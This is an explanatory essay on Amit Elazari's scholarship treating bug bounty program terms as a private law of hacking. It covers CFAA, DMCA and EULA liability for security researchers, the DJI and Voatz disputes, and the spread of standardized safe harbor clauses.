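# Amit Elazari on bug bounty terms as private cybersecurity law

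## What are bug bounties, and why did Elazari treat their terms as law?

A bug bounty program is an organization's standing offer to pay or credit outsiders who report security flaws in its systems, under rules it publishes. Amit Elazari, a legal scholar who later headed cybersecurity policy at Intel, wrote about those rules between 2017 and 2019, for most of that time as a doctoral candidate at the University of California, Berkeley. She argued that the terms of these programs work as a private law of hacking. They largely determine whether a person who probes a company's systems has permission to do so or risks a lawsuit and possibly prosecution.

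### How the programs work

Bug bounties are older than the web. Elazari's conference slides, *The Law and Economics of Bug Bounties* (2018), date them to 1983, when the makers of an operating system called VRTX advertised "Get a Bug (or $1,000) if You Find a Bug". The bug on offer was a Volkswagen Beetle. The economic study *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* gives the modern example of Google, which in November 2010 published a policy on what it would pay outsiders for flaws in public-facing products such as Search and YouTube. By August 2018, according to Elazari's slides, Google had paid out more than $9 million.

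A vulnerability disclosure program is simpler than a bug bounty. It provides a published channel and rules for reporting flaws, usually without payment. Companies have a regulatory reason to maintain at least a disclosure program. The same slides quote the US Federal Trade Commission, which had alleged in many cases that a company's lack of an adequate process for handling researchers' reports was an unreasonable practice.

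Up to four parties have a stake in a bounty. The researcher (Elazari mostly writes "hacker" or "hunter") tests the system and reports bugs. The company owns the system and pays. Often a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd hosts the program, as it does for hundreds of companies, and adds terms of its own. There may also be a third-party vendor, whose software or hosting is part of the company's product but who never invited anyone to attack it. Elazari's slides label this a potential agency problem, meaning that the parties rely on one another to act for them but have different interests. The platform needs hackers, but the companies are its clients. In 2018 Elazari told The Parallax, for its article *Bug bounties have bugs of their own*, that platforms can't force clients to change their terms.

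Ellis and Stevens found in *Bounty Everything*, a report that draws on interviews with hackers, that companies pay researchers by the bug and that the conditions for payment vary greatly between companies. The Parallax put the average payout in 2018 at about $600, compared with top rewards of $200,000 at Google and Apple. Some programs admit only invited researchers, while others are open to anyone. According to *Bug Bounty Platform Openness* (Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer, 2025), open programs attract more researchers and more reports, but potentially more low-value reports too. A company with an open program cannot negotiate individually with thousands of strangers, so it writes one set of rules for all of them.

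### The law a researcher has to worry about

A researcher who tests a login page for flaws does much the same things as a thief, and under US law the main difference is whether the person has permission.

The main federal anti-hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA). Its broadest offence covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or "exceeds authorized access", and thereby obtains information. Under the Act, a person exceeds authorized access if she has permission to use a computer and uses it to obtain or alter information that she is not entitled to obtain or alter. The Supreme Court read that definition narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021, after Elazari had made her argument. The Act does not define "authorization". Prosecutors can bring charges under the Act, and a company can also sue, usually once its losses reach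 $5,000 within a year. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group in Washington, called the Act unduly vague and named it among the laws that discourage security research (CDT, 2017).

The second statute is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids people to circumvent technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Since software is a copyrighted work, breaking the encryption on a device's firmware can violate section 1201 even if the researcher copies nothing. Every three years the Librarian of Congress may grant temporary exemptions, and one of them covers security research. The version of October 2018 had these conditions:

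- The researcher worked on a lawfully acquired device, or on a computer system whose owner or operator had authorized the work.
- The sole purpose was good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a security flaw, in an environment designed to avoid harm to anyone.
- The resulting information served primarily to make that class of devices safer, and nobody used or kept it in a way that facilitated copyright infringement.
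- The research violated no other applicable law, the CFAA included.

Elazari adds in her Berkeley dissertation, *Unconscionability 2.0 and the IP Boilerplate* (2018), that the Copyright Office interprets "solely" as referring to the researcher's purpose at the moment of circumvention, so publishing the results afterwards does not forfeit the exemption. In 2021 the Librarian replaced the last condition with a warning that qualifying for the exemption is no defense to claims under other laws. In October 2024 the Librarian renewed the exemption until October 2027.

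The DMCA exemption helps a person who buys a smart lock and takes it apart at home. It does much less for someone probing a company's live servers, who needs the operator's authorization under both the exemption and the CFAA. Under the 2018 version, a researcher who broke the CFAA also lost the DMCA exemption.

Researchers can also be liable under contract law. Software usually comes with an end-user license agreement (EULA), which often forbids reverse engineering (working out how software functions from the finished product). Elazari points out in the dissertation that these clauses often continue to ban research that the exemption permits, so a researcher who is safe under copyright law can still face a claim for breach of contract.

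### From authorization to private law

Elazari's case for treating bounty terms as law comes down to a short chain of reasoning. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. Whether a test of someone else's computer breaks the CFAA depends on whether the tester had authorization.
2. The owner of the computer is the one who can give it.
3. An owner who runs a bounty program gives authorization, or neglects to give it, in a standard form contract that every participant gets in the same words.
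4. So whoever drafts that contract decides, in effect, which testing is lawful.

The first step comes from the statute itself. A paper from the Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, gives the usual reasoning for the second. Laws against computer intrusion protect the owner's exclusive possession and control, much as the old tort of trespass to chattels does, so the owner can also authorize access. The third step is an observation about the industry, which Elazari made in an article for Tripwire, a security company, ahead of a talk in July 2017. She wrote that sponsors and platforms prescribe the terms through several layers of contracts that hackers can only take or leave.

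The second step has exceptions. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2017), which Elazari cites in the dissertation, a federal district court held at a preliminary stage that a company scraping publicly viewable LinkedIn pages did not violate the CFAA by getting around LinkedIn's blocks. So an owner's refusal doesn't always make access a CFAA violation, at least where the data requires no login. An owner's permission has limits too, since a company cannot authorize tests on a vendor's machines.

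One could also object to step three that a public invitation to hack is already authorization, whatever the fine print says. That is probably right for the simplest cases, since a company that invited strangers to attack its website would struggle to justify suing one of them for doing so. But the researcher would have to make this argument as a defendant, possibly against a EULA that the program's own terms had incorporated and that expressly forbids hacking. The conclusion still matters if the drafter can leave the question open and the researcher bears the risk. Elazari's usual wording is closer to this weaker claim. She writes that the terms shift the *risk* of liability onto hackers, not that they make the testing illegal.

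### Private ordering and boilerplate

Legal scholars use the term private ordering for rules that private parties, rather than legislators and courts, make through contracts, technology or markets. One of its main tools is boilerplate, or the standard form contract, which one side writes and offers to everyone without negotiation. Elazari's dissertation is mostly about boilerplate in intellectual property, and it shows where the idea behind the bug bounty work comes from.

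Elazari takes the phrase "private law" from Friedrich Kessler, who argued in a 1943 article on contracts of adhesion (his term for take-it-or-leave-it contracts) that freedom of contract must mean different things for different types of contract. She takes the charge of "democratic degradation" from Margaret Jane Radin's *Boilerplate* (2012), in which a legislature grants people rights and a firm then cancels them for millions of customers at once in its fine print. Orly Lobel's *The Law of the Platform* (2016) gives her a name for the rules of the platform economy. She narrows that name to the way platforms use boilerplate to get around existing intellectual property law.

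Elazari opens with the example of Vania Heymann, a design student in Jerusalem who posted his coursework videos on YouTube and later directed a celebrated interactive video for Bob Dylan's "Like a Rolling Stone". The standard contract he had signed on admission gave his academy the rights to his coursework and required its president's written consent to publish any of it. Nobody enforced the clause, and Elazari asks what would have happened if he had read and obeyed it.

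People mostly don't read such clauses. Elazari cites a study by Yannis Bakos and colleagues of 48,154 consumers browsing the sites of 90 online software companies. Of the visitors to software retailers, 0.08% opened the license agreement. James Gibson found that buying a single computer involved between 12 and 27 contracts, totaling up to 96,641 words. A bounty hunter can likewise be subject to the company's program rules, the platform's terms and the product's EULA all at once.

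Elazari lists cybersecurity among the fields where private parties write much of the governing law. Contract terms affected security research even before bug bounties. The dissertation draws on a 2015 Berkeley workshop report that described contract terms meant to limit most of the testing behind a study that exposed critical flaws in voting machines.

Unlike the boilerplate in the Heymann case, which took away rights that copyright law gave the student, bug bounty terms can permit research that anti-hacking law otherwise forbids. This helps explain why Elazari, who is so critical of fine print elsewhere, wanted more and better fine print here. In *#legalbugbounty*, the text of her project to standardize the terms, she looks forward to the bounty economy becoming "an alternate private legal regime" that celebrates well-meant hacking.

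### A thesis with two halves

Elazari's main text on the subject is *Private Ordering Shaping Cybersecurity Policy* (2018), whose abstract makes two claims that are in tension. She argues that industry has used form contracts and market mechanisms to build a working alternative to "murky and overbroad" anti-hacking laws. Bounty contracts invite more than 120,000 hackers to trade vulnerabilities legally, for money and reputation, and without form contracts this economy "wouldn't be sustainable". She also argues that companies and platforms dictate the rules, and that their terms often put hackers "in 'legal' harm's way", exposing them to civil and criminal liability where the terms could have authorized access.

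Bug bounty contracts can create a legal market and still expose the people trading in it to legal risk, because selling a report is legally separate from the testing that produced it. Selling a report to the company whose system has the flaw is lawful, and it offers an open alternative to the black market. But a contract can promise payment for the report without authorizing the testing.

The abstract supports the first half of the claim mainly with the size of the market. The figure of 120,000 is probably a sum of platform head counts, since Elazari's August 2018 slides list more than 53,000 researchers at Bugcrowd and more than 70,000 at HackerOne. That sum would count anyone registered on both platforms twice, and it doesn't show how many of them ever test anything. A large market also doesn't prove that the contracts sustain it. Hackers may come for the money and recognition and never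 open the terms, and in the Tripwire article Elazari asks hunters whether they have ever paid attention to the legal fine print. Still, it is hard to see how a company could make a standing offer to tens of thousands of strangers except in a standard form, so the claim seems safe to that extent.

The second half of the argument doesn't depend on hackers reading the terms, since the terms allocate risk either way. It does require a count of how many programs have bad terms. In her July 2017 abstract, Elazari wrote that companies and platforms "often" expose hackers to risk. She wrote "sometimes" in the January 2018 abstract and "often" again in April.

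### How the argument developed

Elazari began as an advocate of bug bounty programs. She published *Bug Bounty Programs as a Corporate Governance Best Practice Mechanism* in March 2017 under her fuller surname (Elazari Bar On, 2017). The article recommends bounties to company boards as a fairly cheap and independent way to learn about their companies' security holes, and it does not criticize the programs' terms.

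Elazari presented her criticism four months later, on July 25, 2017, at BSidesLV, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. *Hacking the Law* (Elazari, 2017) surveyed program terms and called on hackers to unite and negotiate for better ones. The Tripwire article describes a survey of "tens" of terms, while her slides from August 2018 refer to hundreds. She gave the talk again at the Enigma conference in January 2018. The abstract for that version (Elazari, 2018) also proposes that the industry standardize its legal terms, in light of a framework for disclosure programs that the US Department of Justice had recently issued.

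The 42-page draft of Elazari's main paper is dated April 12, 2018, and went up on SSRN, a repository for working papers, in May. In August she spoke at the USENIX Security conference in Baltimore. Her talk, *The Law and Economics of Bug Bounties* (Elazari Bar On, 2018), put more weight on incentives, arguing that poor policies endanger hackers and also change what they are willing to do. Her dissertation followed in the autumn. The final version of the main paper appeared in April 2019 as chapter 12 of *Rewired*, a Wiley volume on cybersecurity governance edited by Ryan Ellis and Vivek Mohan.

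## How can a program's terms leave a researcher exposed?

Most bug bounty programs tell researchers clearly which websites and apps they may test. Far fewer state that the company authorizes the testing, and under which laws. In August 2018, after reading hundreds of programs' terms by her estimate, Elazari reported that such safe harbors were the exception. In her talks and slides, she identifies five faults in the terms. Most of them help the company if it takes action against a researcher, and one exposes the researcher to a claim by a third party.

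### Five faults

A typical policy lists the company's main website as in scope, excludes its blog and names the kinds of bug that earn money. Without a matching legal scope, it doesn't explicitly authorize access under the CFAA or allow researchers to get around technical protections despite the DMCA. The invitation may imply permission for simple tests, but that argument gets weaker with each step the policy doesn't mention, such as opening a customer's file to check that strangers can read it. If the company thinks a researcher went too far by opening the file, it can bring a CFAA claim, and also a DMCA claim if she broke encryption to reach it.

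Many policies also instruct researchers to comply with all applicable laws. Elazari lists Twitter, Yahoo, AVG, Google and NetGear as examples, and *The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs*, by Laszka, Zhao and colleagues, gives such reminders their own subcategory in its classification of HackerOne policies. If a policy includes this instruction but grants no authorization, the researcher has promised to obey a law she can comply with only if the company authorizes her work. She is mainly exposed to a CFAA claim, but the company could also sue her for breach of contract. The instruction does little damage when the policy also grants permission. GitHub, for example, expects researchers to comply with applicable laws but also waives DMCA claims over the applications in its program.

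Some programs apply the product's end-user license agreement to the researcher. Companies write these agreements with customers and competitors in mind, and the usual ban on reverse engineering can cover the same work that the company invites on its bounty page. The researcher could then face a claim for breach of contract even where no anti-hacking law applies. The company could also point to the ban as evidence that it never authorized the testing.

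Terms spread over several linked documents create a similar problem, because the researcher has to work out which one prevails. Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms* incorporate additional resources, and a researcher who breaks those rules may forfeit rewards on the whole platform. Anyone who takes part in the drone maker DJI's program under its current terms accepts the agreement, the privacy policy and any rules that DJI publishes later. A researcher who misreads the order of precedence risks a contract claim, and possibly a CFAA claim if the document she missed was the one that limited her access. When Laszka and colleagues examined HackerOne, a program's own policy clearly overrode the platform's guidelines. But the guidelines told researchers to review that policy before submitting a report, although they needed to read it before testing.

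The last fault concerns components that belong to a vendor, which can bring its own CFAA, DMCA or contract claim regardless of what the company has promised the researcher. GitHub warns researchers that it cannot bind third parties or authorize research on their behalf. Some companies exclude third-party systems from the technical scope, as Shopify did with three web addresses. A company can fix the other four faults by redrafting its own terms, but it needs the vendor's consent to fix this one.

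Platforms are well placed to press for better drafting because they see the terms of hundreds of programs. But Elazari did not expect researchers to be able to rely on platforms, and her Tripwire article gave the conflicts of interest she foresaw as one reason for hackers to unite. According to Laszka and colleagues, HackerOne's own guidelines offered only high-level guidance and left critical issues mainly to each program, which fits Elazari's view. Platforms also have a reason to resist her worst case, because they sell companies access to researchers, who may leave if clients start threatening them.

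### A bounty page and a EULA that disagree

Elazari quotes a term under which submitting a bug "constitutes acceptance of our End User License Agreement" (EULA). She also quotes the EULA of AVG, an antivirus company. Under that agreement, users may not "reverse engineer, disassemble, decompile, translate, reconstruct, transform or extract" any part of the product. They also may not attempt to gain "unauthorized access" to it or to connected networks by any means, including "hacking, spoofing or seeking to circumvent or defeat" security measures.

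Suppose an antivirus company has both terms, and its bounty page invites reports about its desktop program and its update server. A researcher installs the program on her own laptop, decompiles it and breaks the encryption on one of its modules. She finds a flaw there that lets her send the update server a forged request. She sends one to confirm that it works, then stops and reports the bug. She has followed the bounty page throughout.

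The simplest claim is breach of contract, because the researcher decompiled the program and the EULA forbids it. Under the submission term, she accepts the EULA only after she has finished testing, but she probably clicked "I agree" when she installed the software. Courts have enforced such bans. In her dissertation, Elazari discusses *Baystate*, in which a federal appeals court upheld a contractual waiver of the right to reverse engineer, even though it described fair use as a statutory right. The researcher's best reply is that the bounty page waived the ban, or that a specific invitation should prevail over general boilerplate. That reply is decent unless the EULA has a clause giving it precedence. The company would also struggle to show much loss from a bug report it had asked for.

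The researcher owns the laptop, so a CFAA claim would have to be about the server. AVG's wording forbids only "unauthorized" access to networks, so the claim depends on whether the bounty page authorized her access. The company would argue that the EULA lists spoofing as a forbidden means and that she sent a forged request. Before *Van Buren*, some federal courts accepted that a person who broke written restrictions on use had exceeded authorized access. The $5,000 threshold for a civil suit offers little protection, because the cost of investigating an intrusion counts toward it.

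The DMCA claim concerns the encrypted module. Under section 1201, circumvention means getting past a protection without the copyright owner's authority. The two documents conflict here too, because the bounty page implies that authority and the EULA denies it. The security research exemption should cover work on her own laptop, but before 2021 she might also have lost that protection if her work on the server violated the CFAA.

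A court could easily reject all three claims because the company had invited the work. The contract claim rests on the clearest text but would probably bring the smallest damages. The CFAA claim is more doubtful, but it raises the possibility of prosecution, so a researcher who receives a lawyer's letter has to take it seriously.

### DJI and Kevin Finisterre

Elazari began her August 2018 talk with a dispute in which a researcher received such a letter. DJI launched a bounty program in late August 2017, with rewards of $100 to $30,000 (Meyer, 2017, *Drone-Maker DJI Wants You to Find Its Weak Spots*). It published no rules. According to CyberScoop's *How DJI fumbled its bug bounty program and created a PR nightmare*, researchers had only a vague one-page press release to go on. One of them was Kevin Finisterre, a drone security specialist. He worked for Department 13, which made counter-drone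 technology, but said he did this research independently. He wrote to DJI to ask whether its servers were in scope.

*Don’t mess with bug bounty hunters, DJI full infrastructure compromise* (sUAS News, 2017) includes extracts from Finisterre's account. On September 26, while still waiting for DJI's answer, he found publicly visible keys to the company's Amazon cloud storage. The next day DJI replied that the program covered "all the security issues in firmware, application and servers". Finisterre spent the next few hours examining what the keys exposed. He found flight logs, passports and driver's licenses, and searched the data for ".mil" and ".gov" to judge how serious the leak was.

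Finisterre sent DJI a 31-page report and learned that he had earned the top reward of $30,000, according to The Next Web's *Researcher informs drone maker DJI about bugs, gets called a ‘hacker’* (2017). To collect it, he had to sign an agreement he had not seen when he did the testing. SecurityWeek quotes him as saying that the agreement offered researchers no protection and put his right to work and freedom of speech at risk. While he was negotiating with a DJI representative in the United States, the company's legal department in China sent him an unsigned letter that raised the CFAA. CyberScoop reports that the letter accused him of hacking into a system that was off limits, although a DJI employee had approved such activity by email weeks earlier. Finisterre consulted lawyers, gave up the money and published his account on November 16.

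DJI (2017) gave a different account in a statement the same day, describing Finisterre as a "hacker" who had refused its standard terms and threatened the company. It then told The Next Web that it "did warn" him with a draft letter about unauthorized use of the data he had found. On November 25, DJI (2017) denied that it had threatened a participant or required his silence. By its account, Finisterre did not complain about the draft letter when he received it and kept negotiating for two weeks. DJI says its last offer asked for 90 days of confidentiality, after which he could publish the facts of his discovery, and that he agreed to this in principle before he walked away. It also says it had paid almost a dozen other researchers. However, Murison (2017) reported in *Inside DJI’s Flawed Bug Bounty Program* that most of the researchers DJI had offered bounties had turned down the agreement.

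The two accounts differ in tone, but both include the letter, and neither disputes that the two sides were still negotiating terms after the testing was over. DJI's last offer on confidentiality looks reasonable, since HackerOne's guidelines at the time let researchers publish only after 180 days. DJI's email about scope is much harder to reconcile with a letter about off-limits systems. Its better argument is about the data. The email put servers in scope, but the part Finisterre published did not specify how many customer records a researcher could open once inside. SecurityWeek found the security community divided on this, with some people saying Finisterre should not have accessed the data at all.

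The dispute clearly shows technical scope without legal scope. It is weaker evidence about boilerplate because DJI had none when Finisterre was testing. When the company published terms that November, Murison noted, they required researchers to cover DJI's losses and legal fees from claims connected to their reports. DJI later added safe harbor wording. Executives at Bugcrowd and HackerOne vouched for Finisterre as a respected researcher, which counts a little against the worry about platforms. But DJI appears to have run the program without either company, so vouching for him probably didn't lose them a client.

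### How good is the evidence?

Elazari's survey is the broadest source on how companies word their terms, but also the hardest to check. In her talk abstracts, her slides and the abstract of her main paper, she doesn't explain how she chose the programs or classified their terms, and she gives no percentage for any of the five faults. Her quotations show that the faults exist, but not how common each one is.

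Elazari cites Laszka and colleagues, who downloaded the policies of 111 public programs on HackerOne in January 2016 and had a detailed history for 77 of them. Of those 77, 17 (22%) had a clause about legal action. In slides, Elazari describes these clauses as promises not to sue, but the paper's count includes any clause on when a company "may (or may not)" sue, so the number of actual promises could be lower. The share could also be 15%, because the paper's diagram for all 111 programs appears to add up to the same 17. Either way, most public programs on the platform had no clause about lawsuits. The figures are from one platform, leave out private programs and predate Elazari's survey by more than a year.

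In the same study, the policies averaged 39.6 on the Flesch reading-ease scale, where higher is easier. That score calls for some college education. Eighteen policies scored below 30, a level that typically requires a degree. But the average policy was only 481 words long, so much of the reading burden must come from the documents they link to.

Findings by Laszka and colleagues also bear on Elazari's claim that legal terms affect what hackers do. Programs with a legal action clause fixed an average of 134 reported bugs a year, against 50 for programs without one. But the effect of the clause was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for factors such as a program's age, average bounty and other clauses. That analysis covered only 54 programs, so a real effect could easily have gone undetected.

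Many researchers fear legal action, but that fear doesn't seem to be what usually keeps them from coordinating disclosure with vendors. Elazari's slides cite a survey of 414 security researchers by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, which she dates to September 2015. In the survey, 60% named the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor to disclose a flaw. Yet 92% generally took part in some form of coordinated disclosure, and those who had disclosed flaws in other ways mostly blamed unmet expectations about communication. The question about legal threats covered vendors in general, many of which had no bounty program.

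In 2018, the Center for Democracy & Technology published 20 interviews that give more direct evidence of what researchers do. Half of the researchers named the CFAA as a primary source of risk, and more than half of those ten said they avoided some or all research that might implicate it. Nearly half of the 20 mentioned the DMCA. The sample is small and the interviews covered security research as a whole, but they suggest that the law stops some work before anyone could sue over it.

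There is much less evidence of lawsuits against people who took part in a bounty program. In a 2018 talk abstract, Elazari counted "one public story" of a company allegedly threatening a bug hunter under the CFAA, which fits the DJI case but describes a threat rather than a lawsuit. Organizations have sued researchers in other settings. According to MIT course slides, the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority filed a complaint on August 8, 2008, over a talk that researchers planned to give at the DEF CON hacker conference about flaws in its fare system. But those researchers were not responding to an invitation to test anything.

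It's unclear what the lack of bounty cases shows. Companies may not want to sue people they invited, in which case the bad wording matters less than Elazari feared. Or researchers may avoid the riskiest programs and settle disputes privately. Finisterre's dispute became public because he turned down $30,000, and a researcher who needed the money more might have signed.

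## What did she propose, and how far was it adopted?

Elazari's main proposal was a standard safe harbor, a few sentences that any company could paste into its program to authorize in-scope testing and rule out legal action over it. She built it on government wording. The U.S. Department of Justice's *A Framework for a Vulnerability Disclosure Program for Online Systems* (2017) came out in July 2017, the month of her first talk on the subject. It offers three sample statements that an organization might make:

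- It will not sue over accidental, good-faith violations of its policy, or complain to law enforcement about unintentional ones.
- It considers conduct consistent with the policy to be "authorized" under the CFAA.
- If a third party takes legal action against someone who followed the policy, it will make that compliance known to the public or the court.

In her August 2018 slides, Elazari extended the authorization to the DMCA and to other anti-hacking laws, such as section 502(c) of the California Penal Code. She also proposed a clause giving the bounty terms priority over the EULA, and another limiting when a company may pass a report to a vendor.

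### How the clauses repair the terms

The authorization clause matters most, because it states the legal scope that many programs omit. If a company only promises not to sue, the testing may still be illegal and a prosecutor can still bring charges. If the company authorizes the testing in advance, a prosecutor can hardly show that the access was "without authorization". The clause also lets the researcher follow an instruction to comply with all laws. The current model clause from disclose.io, the project that later absorbed Elazari's, still contains that instruction, right after it authorizes the research.

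Elazari's extension to other laws fills a gap that the U.S. Department of Justice had pointed out. Its guidance covered online systems and the CFAA, and it warned in a footnote that hands-on examination of software or devices might raise other legal issues. A researcher who decrypts a product's firmware has a problem under the DMCA that permission under the CFAA doesn't solve. The researcher could also have a problem under section 502(c) of the California Penal Code, which creates separate state offences for access without permission.

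The promise about good-faith violations covers only accidental ones, so it does not extend to a researcher who deliberately opens a customer's file to confirm a leak, however good her motives. For cases like that, the department relies on companies to write clearer rules. It suggests, for example, that a company could let researchers view sensitive data only as far as they need to identify a flaw, and forbid them to keep it. It also advises companies to decide who can give authoritative answers about what the program allows. Both steps would have helped in the DJI dispute, where an employee's email contradicted a lawyer's letter about the program's scope.

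Under the priority clause, the bounty terms prevail wherever they are inconsistent with the user agreement. This addresses EULA bans on reverse engineering and makes clear which of several linked documents the researcher should follow. But if a bounty page invites reports about a program and never mentions decompiling it, the company can argue that the page and the EULA's ban are consistent. Elazari also recommends an outright exemption, which is safer. In the disclose.io clause, *Safe Harbor*, the company waives any terms of service that would interfere with the research.

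Vendors are the hardest problem. The U.S. Department of Justice gives the example of a company that keeps its data on a cloud provider's servers, alongside other customers' data. Without an agreement with the provider, the company may have no power to authorize tests there. The department's third statement only gives the researcher helpful evidence once someone has taken action against her. Elazari wanted companies to get commitments from their vendors in advance, and to withhold a researcher's report from any vendor that had not promised to leave the researcher alone. GitHub has a similar rule. Before it shares the substance of a report with a vendor, it tells the researcher, removes identifying details and obtains a commitment from the vendor. The vendor may still spot the test in its own logs. Withholding reports can also harm other people, because a vendor that refuses to commit may not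 hear about the flaw.

The Justice Department described its framework as "assistance, not authority", so the sample statements have no legal force until a company adopts them. Still, federal prosecutors would find it awkward to charge someone whose permission followed their own department's wording.

### The case for one standard text

Elazari wanted companies to adopt better, standardized safe harbor wording. Her model was Creative Commons, the nonprofit whose standard copyright licenses let a photographer grant permission with a label that other people already understand. In #legalbugbounty, she argues that most programs have similar legal concerns and can share language, although government bodies and financial firms may need adjustments. A company would save on drafting, and a hacker who had learned the standard could quickly check whether a program used it. She expected companies' terms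 to affect their reputations, which would start a "race-to-the-top".

Her dissertation gives a reason to doubt this. She calls a term salient if people notice it and consider it when they choose. Few people read boilerplate, so most of its terms are not salient, and firms have little reason to compete on them. If fewer than one software shopper in a thousand opens the license, a company might expect equally little reward for offering a good safe harbor.

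A standard partly answers that doubt, because a hacker can look for a label without reading the contract. Hackers also choose programs repeatedly and have more to lose from bad terms than software buyers do. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023) offers mixed evidence. When asked to list what they considered in choosing a program, only four hunters mentioned safe harbor, although it ranked as fairly important. In interviews, 16 hunters, a majority, called programs without safe harbor risky. Six said they would not consider such a program, while four avoided only companies that had already sued hunters. Eight recalled cases of legal action against hunters, which suggests that some disputes are missing from the public record.

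Saying no in an interview is easy, and some of the six might well make an exception for a large reward. But if a company loses even a few skilled hunters to programs with better terms, it has some reason to improve its own. That supports a modest version of the race to the top.

The platforms have since built something like the reputation system Elazari described. Bugcrowd uses icons to mark programs that offer full or partial safe harbor (*Disclose.io and Safe Harbor*), and HackerOne puts a badge on the pages of programs that adopt its standard text.

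### Bargaining and the courts

Elazari had two other remedies for companies that would not improve their terms voluntarily. In her 2017 talk she urged hackers to unite and negotiate. They have some leverage, since a bounty program is worthless without them. But they live in many countries and compete with one another, and programs typically pay only the first person to report a flaw, so a hunter who refuses bad terms may leave the money to someone else. Most of the researchers to whom DJI offered bounties reportedly rejected its agreement, and the company later improved its terms. The refusals somewhat resembled a strike, but nobody organized them, and the bad publicity may have mattered more.

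Her other remedy relies on unconscionability, the doctrine that lets a court refuse to enforce a grossly unfair contract term. Courts ask how the parties made the contract (the procedural part) and what the term does (the substantive part). In the version she calls "Unconscionability 2.0", a court would consider both whether the term was salient and whether it undermined the policy behind a statute. The court would presume that a term waiving a statutory right, such as fair use, is unconscionable unless the company could justify it.

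She suggests that courts not enforce a ban on tinkering against security research that the DMCA exemption permits. If a smart lock's EULA forbade all reverse engineering, the ban would not apply to an owner who decompiled the lock's software to look for flaws in good faith, but it could still apply to one who wanted to copy the code. Elazari adds that a term a court finds unconscionable could not give rise to CFAA liability either, which would make contract law, the DMCA and the CFAA consistent. She would treat negotiated contracts more leniently, since a firm might have good reason to protect its trade secrets from a business partner.

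Unlike a safe harbor, this remedy doesn't require the company's cooperation. But it depends on the exemption creating something like a statutory right to do research, which Elazari presents only as a possible argument. The *Baystate* decision, which enforced a ban on reverse engineering, weighs against that argument. The exemption also does little for tests on live servers. Opponents of unconscionability have long complained that it is too vague, and Elazari replies that the standard must be flexible because no legislator can foresee every abusive term. That reply is a good defense of the doctrine in court, but it is less helpful to a researcher who wants to know whether she is safe before she starts testing.

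### Adoption

The #legalbugbounty repository dates from March 29, 2018, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open source software. Anyone was free to copy Elazari's text. That August, Bugcrowd launched disclose.io, which combined her project with work by Bugcrowd's founder Casey Ellis, CipherLaw and Dropbox. In her post about the launch, Elazari counted around 19 companies whose terms followed the Justice Department's guidance and also dealt with the DMCA. Her slides from the same month list more than 700 programs at Bugcrowd and more than 800 at HackerOne, so adoption was probably not much above 1%.

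DJI was among the companies that came to adopt legal protections for researchers. In its revised terms, which Elazari quotes, DJI grants limited "authorized access" under the CFAA, waives DMCA claims and promises to speak up for compliant researchers if anyone else takes action against them. But the grant applies to people "abiding by these terms", and the passage contains no exception for accidental violations.

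The platforms then made safe harbors much easier to adopt. HackerOne (2026) dates its Gold Standard Safe Harbor to 2022 and announced a separate version for AI research in January 2026. The Gold Standard is now on by default for new programs, and a company has to contact HackerOne to opt out. This may well do more for adoption than reputation does, since a new program gets decent terms by doing nothing. *Policy Pulse* (2026), disclose.io's newsletter, reported in July 2026 that four governments had also issued guidance telling software makers to publish safe harbor language.

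Estimates of how many programs have a safe harbor differ widely. HackerOne says that all top-tier programs and most organizations with a disclosure program provide one. But according to *The disclose.io Maturity Model*, which grades programs on six levels, "most programs aren't anywhere near safe harbor yet". HackerOne has a commercial interest in presenting safe harbors as normal. The disclose.io directory covers thousands of organizations, including some that publish only a contact address, so its average is bound to be lower.

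Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 AI vendors and found that 96 offered no way to report a flaw, and so had no policy to which they could add a safe harbor. Only 48 of the other 168 mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. At the remaining 120, even a good safe harbor could leave a researcher unsure whether testing the AI model itself was in scope.

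The disclose.io model distinguishes a partial safe harbor, in which the company promises not to take legal action, from a full one, which also authorizes the testing. In June 2026, Procter & Gamble was the only Fortune 100 company with a full rating, but the raters had read only 22 companies' policies directly, so there could be others. Boeing's policy authorized access under anti-hacking laws and waived conflicting terms, but was rated partial, apparently because it did not cover the DMCA. UnitedHealth's policy asked for bug reports but prohibited hacking and penetration testing.

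It's hard to say how much of this was Elazari's doing, because the Justice Department wrote the core of the safe harbor and others were working on similar texts. But the current *Safe Harbor* clause makes four statements about permitted research, and two of them, on circumvention and terms of service, address gaps in the department's wording that she had set out to fill.

### Voatz and the limits of a promise

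Voatz, which makes a mobile voting app, reported a student to state authorities in 2019 for "unauthorized activity" despite having a safe harbor, according to *Response to Voatz's Supreme Court Amicus Brief* (2020). The open letter's signatories include the security researcher Jack Cable, Congressman Jim Langevin and the Center for Democracy & Technology. When the student did the testing, Voatz's bounty terms treated all activity consistent with its policy as authorized and promised not to take legal action. Shortly after the referral became news, Voatz changed its safe harbor to exclude what the student had done. In March 2020, HackerOne removed Voatz from its platform, the first time it had removed any company.

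In its Supreme Court brief in *Van Buren*, Voatz wrote that it had reported the student because no one had requested authorization, either privately or through the bounty program. It also argued that publicizing unvalidated flaws can do harm. According to SecurityWeek's *Voatz Under Fire From Infosec Community Over Its Views on Security Research*, the company wanted to leave testing to authorized parties, such as consultants and participants in bounty programs. Its worry about elections was reasonable. A company can't easily tell a student from an attacker while people are voting, and the letter's signatories cite press reports of an FBI investigation into an attempted hack of a voting app during the 2018 midterms.

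But Voatz's program was public, and the signatories point out that it required no prior permission. If the company had wanted to keep researchers away from live elections, it could have said so in the rules beforehand. The later change, which Voatz might call a clarification, came too late to help a student who had already done the testing.

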